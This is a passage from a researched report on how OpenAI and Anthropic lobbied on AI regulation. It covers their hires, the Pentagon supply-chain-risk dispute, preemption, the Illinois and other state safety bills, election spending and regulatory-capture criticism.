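Anthropic kept hiring Democrats. Avenue Solutions, a Democratic-aligned firm, had just registered to lobby for Anthropic when the Washington Examiner published its article. Two of the three new in-house lobbyists on Anthropic's report for early 2026 had also worked for Democrats. One of them, Justin Maturo, was a special assistant at the Defense Department until January 2025. Rachel Appleton, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, was on the report for the third quarter of 2025 but not on the one for early 2026. She may have left the company, or she may not have lobbied during that period.

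### The Pentagon dispute and Ballard Partners

Oprysko reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had hired three more outside firms since the start of the year, including Ballard Partners, which she described as "Trump-tied". By then the company was in a serious dispute with the administration.

Anthropic received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, but the two later fell out over what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defense work. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026.

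The designation gave Anthropic a strong reason to want a lobbying firm close to the president, because the executive branch had made the decision and the people best placed to reverse it worked for Trump. But Oprysko does not give the date of the Ballard hire or say that the dispute caused it. Anthropic had already hired Continental Strategy and Fierce, so it would probably have kept adding Republican lobbyists anyway. Its total lobbying spending had also nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2025, before the dispute peaked.

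Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 is firmer evidence that it lobbied on the dispute. Anthropic listed "Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" as a subject, and listed the Defense Department's acceptable use policy under the annual defense authorization bill and defense appropriations. The company was therefore raising the matter in Congress as well as with the White House.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline. Axios reported that the company's lobbyists met officials at Commerce and the Treasury that quarter. Neither department was listed in its first-quarter report. The controls are a likely reason for the meetings with Commerce, but Anthropic was already lobbying on chip export rules, which the department also administers.

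### From research bills to export controls

DLA Piper's early filings for OpenAI cover a much narrower set of subjects. Besides the CREATE AI Act on research computing, ProPublica lists three bills:

- The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act would have required agencies to follow federal guidelines on managing AI risks.
- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of federal candidates.
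- Senator John Thune's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have set transparency and testing rules for some AI systems.

All four bills were about AI as a new technology that might need its own rules. By 2026, Anthropic was lobbying on that question and many others. Its first-quarter report covered energy infrastructure, the workforce and users' wellbeing. It also listed the KIDS Act (a House bill on children's online safety), a Senate bill to create a commission on the future economy, and the budgets of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

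Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and other technology to foreign buyers, are the clearest addition. Anthropic listed them together with distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. It was already lobbying on the Biden administration's chip export rule by the third quarter of 2025. Aquia's filings for the company also cover the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips.

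OpenAI's subjects seem to have changed less. In 2023 it lobbied on cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy and copyright, as well as AI bills. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios, it disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy. These are short press summaries that may leave out newer subjects such as energy, which Miller Strategies listed for OpenAI in 2024. Still, they suggest that Anthropic's long list may not be typical of both companies.

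Axios found that all the major AI developers were still following the government's work on AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026. Gold reported that the labs were also lobbying on antitrust in the third quarter. Regulators' interest may help explain the antitrust lobbying. POGO noted in October that the Federal Trade Commission had recently sent civil subpoenas, an example of how agencies can affect the companies without any new law.

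## Did the lobbying match what the companies said about AI safety regulation?

Oprysko reported whom OpenAI and Anthropic hired, what they paid and what they said the lobbying was for. These details don't show whether the companies lobbied for the rules they called for in public. Federal filings don't record positions on bills either, so the comparison relies on testimony, company statements and other journalists' reporting.

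On that evidence, OpenAI has moved a long way from the rules it proposed in 2023. Anthropic's known positions fit its public statements more closely, though it also tried to soften a major safety bill. However, journalists have published much more about what OpenAI's lobbyists did in private than about what Anthropic's did.

| Proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, safety rules for advanced AI (2024) | Opposed | Sought amendments, then leaned in favor |
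| Federal preemption of state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Lobbied Congress against it |
| Illinois SB 3444, a shield from liability for catastrophes (2026) | Supported | Opposed |
| Illinois SB 3261, safety and child protection plans (2026) | No position reported | Supported |
| Illinois SB 315, safety disclosures and yearly audits (2026) | Supported | Supported |

### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

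In May 2023, after DLA Piper had helped him prepare, Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry. He wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that the government should consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He also wanted companies to test models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. At the hearing, he told Senator John Kennedy that he would require independent experts to audit whether a model met stated safety thresholds, according to a transcript on Hygo News.

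*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* showed, using documents obtained by TIME, that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI legislation while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. This was before OpenAI had a registered lobbyist in Washington.

Early in 2024, OpenAI said it had neither backed nor opposed any specific bill. On July 30 it endorsed three Senate bills (Louisy, 2024, *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy*). The main one, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that set standards and guidelines for AI models. The other two, the CREATE AI Act and the NSF AI Education Act, dealt with research and education, according to IT Brief New Zealand. DLA Piper had already listed the CREATE AI Act in its filings for OpenAI, so in this case the disclosed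 lobbying matched the public position. But none of the three bills would have required a license.

That summer OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lapowsky reported in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* that some longtime OpenAI employees thought the bill was fairly mild and signed an open letter supporting it. The company's strategy chief told staff they were free to sign.

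By March 2025 OpenAI wanted relief from state laws altogether, citing competition with China as a reason (Meyer, 2025, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*). That month Chris Lehane, who runs the company's policy and political work, discussed its priorities at the White House. They included preemption, a federal measure that would override state AI laws, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. In May, Altman testified in Congress for the first time in two years and warned senators against rules that would leave American AI "slowed down", Fortune (2025) reported.

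The sharpest contrast with 2023 came in June 2026, when Altman was urging members of Congress to reject any requirement for federal approval before a company releases a model, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. He asked them instead for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. President Trump had just signed an order letting companies voluntarily submit models for up to 30 days of testing before release. OpenAI had worked on the order with the White House, according to the Revolving Door Project.

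Altman had therefore kept the testing he proposed in 2023 and dropped the license. Companies can change their minds in three years, and dropping a proposal is different from secretly lobbying against it. But the new position fits poorly with what OpenAI told the public a month later. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions on frontier safety, "not solely" the companies. If the government can test a model but can't stop its release, the company still makes the most important decision, which is whether to release it.

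### Lehane's plan for the states

When Congress didn't pass preemption, Lehane turned to the states with a plan he calls "reverse federalism". In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, he said he wanted several large states to pass matching laws that would together serve as a national standard. His model was the technology industry's campaign on data privacy, in which lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates saw those laws as giveaways, partly because they didn't let people sue over violations.

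California and New York passed AI safety laws in late 2025 that require developers to disclose their safety practices and report incidents. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken the California law and had pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to dilute New York's. A spokesperson for California Governor Gavin Newsom denied that any one company had engineered his decisions.

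Calvin has a stake in the dispute, since Encode supported the California bill and opposed OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit company. OpenAI also subpoenaed him, a step the company called routine in litigation. But Lehane himself said that his team had been particularly successful in shaping both laws through the governors. Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act to resemble California's bill, and Lapowsky reported that Lehane praised her for it. New York's legislature had originally included an audit requirement, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the final law has none. It is reasonably clear that OpenAI pushed for the narrower version, but not clear that its lobbying decided the outcome.

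OpenAI's position in Illinois is harder to fit into that pattern. In April 2026 it supported SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability if their AI killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill would have required developers to publish a safety plan but had no means of enforcing this. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on stricter liability bills, calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

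About a month later OpenAI endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill. It applies to AI companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, these companies must publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is a risk of death or serious injury. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, making Illinois the first state to require such audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

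Calvin had expected OpenAI to fight the audits and was pleasantly surprised by its endorsement, which he thought looked like "a deliberate reset" after a haphazard start. A less generous explanation is that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, as experts told Munis, and OpenAI chose the best bill it could get. Either way, it accepted a binding requirement that it could have opposed. OpenAI has since defended the audits in an opinion article in the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, and in his July essay Lehane listed them among the rules he wanted in federal law.

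Lehane also wants limits on what states add. His essay warned of "policy creep" and argued that states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts. The result so far is close to what he wanted. Apart from the Illinois audits, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

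Altman denied in June 2026 that OpenAI was running a massive lobbying campaign. Meta spent about five times as much as OpenAI on federal lobbying in the second quarter, which gives his denial some support. But much of OpenAI's effort had shifted to the states. The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI had reported more than $300,000 in lobbying expenses in California for the 2025–2026 legislative cycle and nearly $140,000 in New York in 2025. In September the company hired three more people for state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. One was Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Senate minority leader.

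### Anthropic against preemption

While OpenAI was asking for preemption, Anthropic was lobbying against it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported in May that Anthropic was urging members of Congress to vote against a bill that would stop states from regulating AI. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Anthropic declined to comment. The lobbying angered White House officials, who complained at a meeting that Anthropic had hired former Biden administration staff.

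This position put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because most technology companies were trying to win the administration's favor. Albergotti thought the lobbying would make little difference, since the bill already faced major obstacles. Congress did not pass the ban, and in December Trump tried to restrict state AI laws by executive order instead. Moore reported that both companies wanted one federal law rather than separate state laws, so they differed mainly over whether to block state laws before Congress had passed a federal one.

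In Illinois, Anthropic's lobbying matched what it said publicly. It opposed SB 3444, which Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. A lobbyist for the company then told a Senate committee that Anthropic supported SB 315, and the company also backed a stricter House bill with child protection rules.

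Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is less consistent. In July 2024 it told California legislators that it would support the bill only if they amended it, and asked them to limit the state's power to enforce it before harm occurred. After they made changes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill outright, but both companies wanted something weaker than the original.

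Anthropic publicly supports tighter US export controls on chips (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*), which is consistent with the subjects in its filings. Albergotti reported that Ben Buchanan, an outside adviser to Anthropic who had helped write the Biden administration's chip export rule, opposed a deal to send advanced chips to Gulf states. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was more measured in public. He supported building data centers abroad with American chips but wanted close scrutiny of their security.

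In November 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The law would also let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Lehane's July essay contains nothing as restrictive as the power to block training. It is not yet known whether Anthropic's lobbyists are promoting the plan, because their fourth-quarter reports aren't due until January 20, 2027.

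### Election money

In election spending, the two companies' leaders have supported opposing sides. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million of company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit that backs congressional candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The nonprofit has ties to three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. It later said it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had not given again (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*).

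Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025, supports candidates who favor lighter regulation. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million of their own money. The Revolving Door Project said this was roughly a third of the network's funding, but it is a fifth of the $125 million that Lapowsky reported the network raised in 2025. Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, and OpenAI stressed that this too was a personal donation.

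OpenAI said on June 1, 2026, that it doesn't direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". The Revolving Door Project finds this hard to reconcile with reports that Lehane took part in early conversations about the network. Lehane could have helped start the network without OpenAI directing it, so that part of the statement may well be true. The claim about visibility is harder to accept if, as The Information reported, Lehane also gives the network informal advice.

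The network's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost the Democratic primary by just over 4,000 votes. Brockman, OpenAI's president, therefore helped pay for a campaign against the sponsor of a bill that OpenAI's lobbyists had worked to change. His donation is evidence of what one of OpenAI's leaders wants, but it wasn't a company donation, as Anthropic's was.

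By April 2026 major AI companies and investors had put almost $200 million into super PACs, according to an Issue One estimate in Fortune (2026). In October Altman said the industry's political spending had failed, according to *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall. Bores's defeat appears to be an exception, although we can't tell from the result how many votes the advertising changed.

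### Taking the companies at their word

The simplest explanation is that both companies want the rules they ask for. The best evidence is that both endorsed the Illinois audits, which bind them. Anthropic also opposed SB 3444, a liability shield that would probably have protected it. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power, a threshold that would likely include Anthropic, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

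Critics can reply that these requirements are light. The Illinois auditors will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In 2023 Altman instead described auditors who would judge a model against set safety thresholds. A company with a lenient framework could pass the Illinois audit without meeting any such threshold, so supporting the law is only modest evidence of wanting strict regulation. The same is true for Anthropic, although it has also supported stricter bills.

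### Asking for rules and weakening bills

A less flattering explanation is that the companies ask for regulation in general but work against particular bills. This fits much of OpenAI's record, including its lobbying in Europe, its opposition to SB 1047 and its part in the changes to New York's law. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, argued that public fear of AI has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule. In an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, which she helps lead, she said their next best move is to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

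OpenAI argues that a patchwork of state laws would confuse consumers and take resources away from safety work, especially at small companies. A company can also reasonably oppose a badly written safety bill. That defense would be stronger if OpenAI had consistently offered an equally strict alternative. The alternative it backed in SB 3444 was far weaker than the bills it had opposed, though SB 315 is an exception. Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047 also fit this explanation, but its opposition to preemption does not, because preemption would have spared it from state bills altogether.

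Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) make a broader version of the criticism in *Generative Influence*, written for Public Citizen. They counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who reported working on AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles in 2025, which was 26 percent of the total, up from 11 percent in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings between lobbyists and clients. They conclude that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI.

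Tanglis and O'Grady's figures show how heavily business interests outnumber others, but not that lobbying caused the deadlock. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI in a lobbying report, whichever side they took, so Anthropic's lobbying against preemption is counted together with other companies' lobbying for it. Congress also failed to pass preemption, which much of the industry wanted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 organizations listed as hiring the most AI lobbyists, so the report is stronger evidence about the industry than about these two companies.

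### The regulatory-capture charge

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve a company's own interests, often by burdening its competitors. He repeated the charge about Amodei's November 2026 plan. Large developers can afford auditors and compliance lawyers more easily than startups can. Limits on chip exports hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and the GAIN AI Act would have favored American chip buyers, including Anthropic.

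The state laws support the charge less well. SB 315 exempts companies with annual revenue of $500 million or less, so most startups don't have to comply. Amodei's waiting period would also slow Anthropic's own work, though it could help companies that are already ahead by making it harder for others to catch up. Sacks isn't neutral, because Anthropic had lobbied against the preemption policy his administration was promoting.

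The same test applies to OpenAI. The liability shield in SB 3444 was for frontier developers, so OpenAI would have gained a protection that smaller competitors lacked. Lehane's national standard would suit a company that already meets it. But a rule can serve a company's interests and still make AI safer. Motives are especially hard to separate on export controls, because the same policy serves both Anthropic's commercial interests and its stated security concerns. Anthropic's opposition to the liability shield is better evidence against Sacks's charge, because the shield would have protected Anthropic too.
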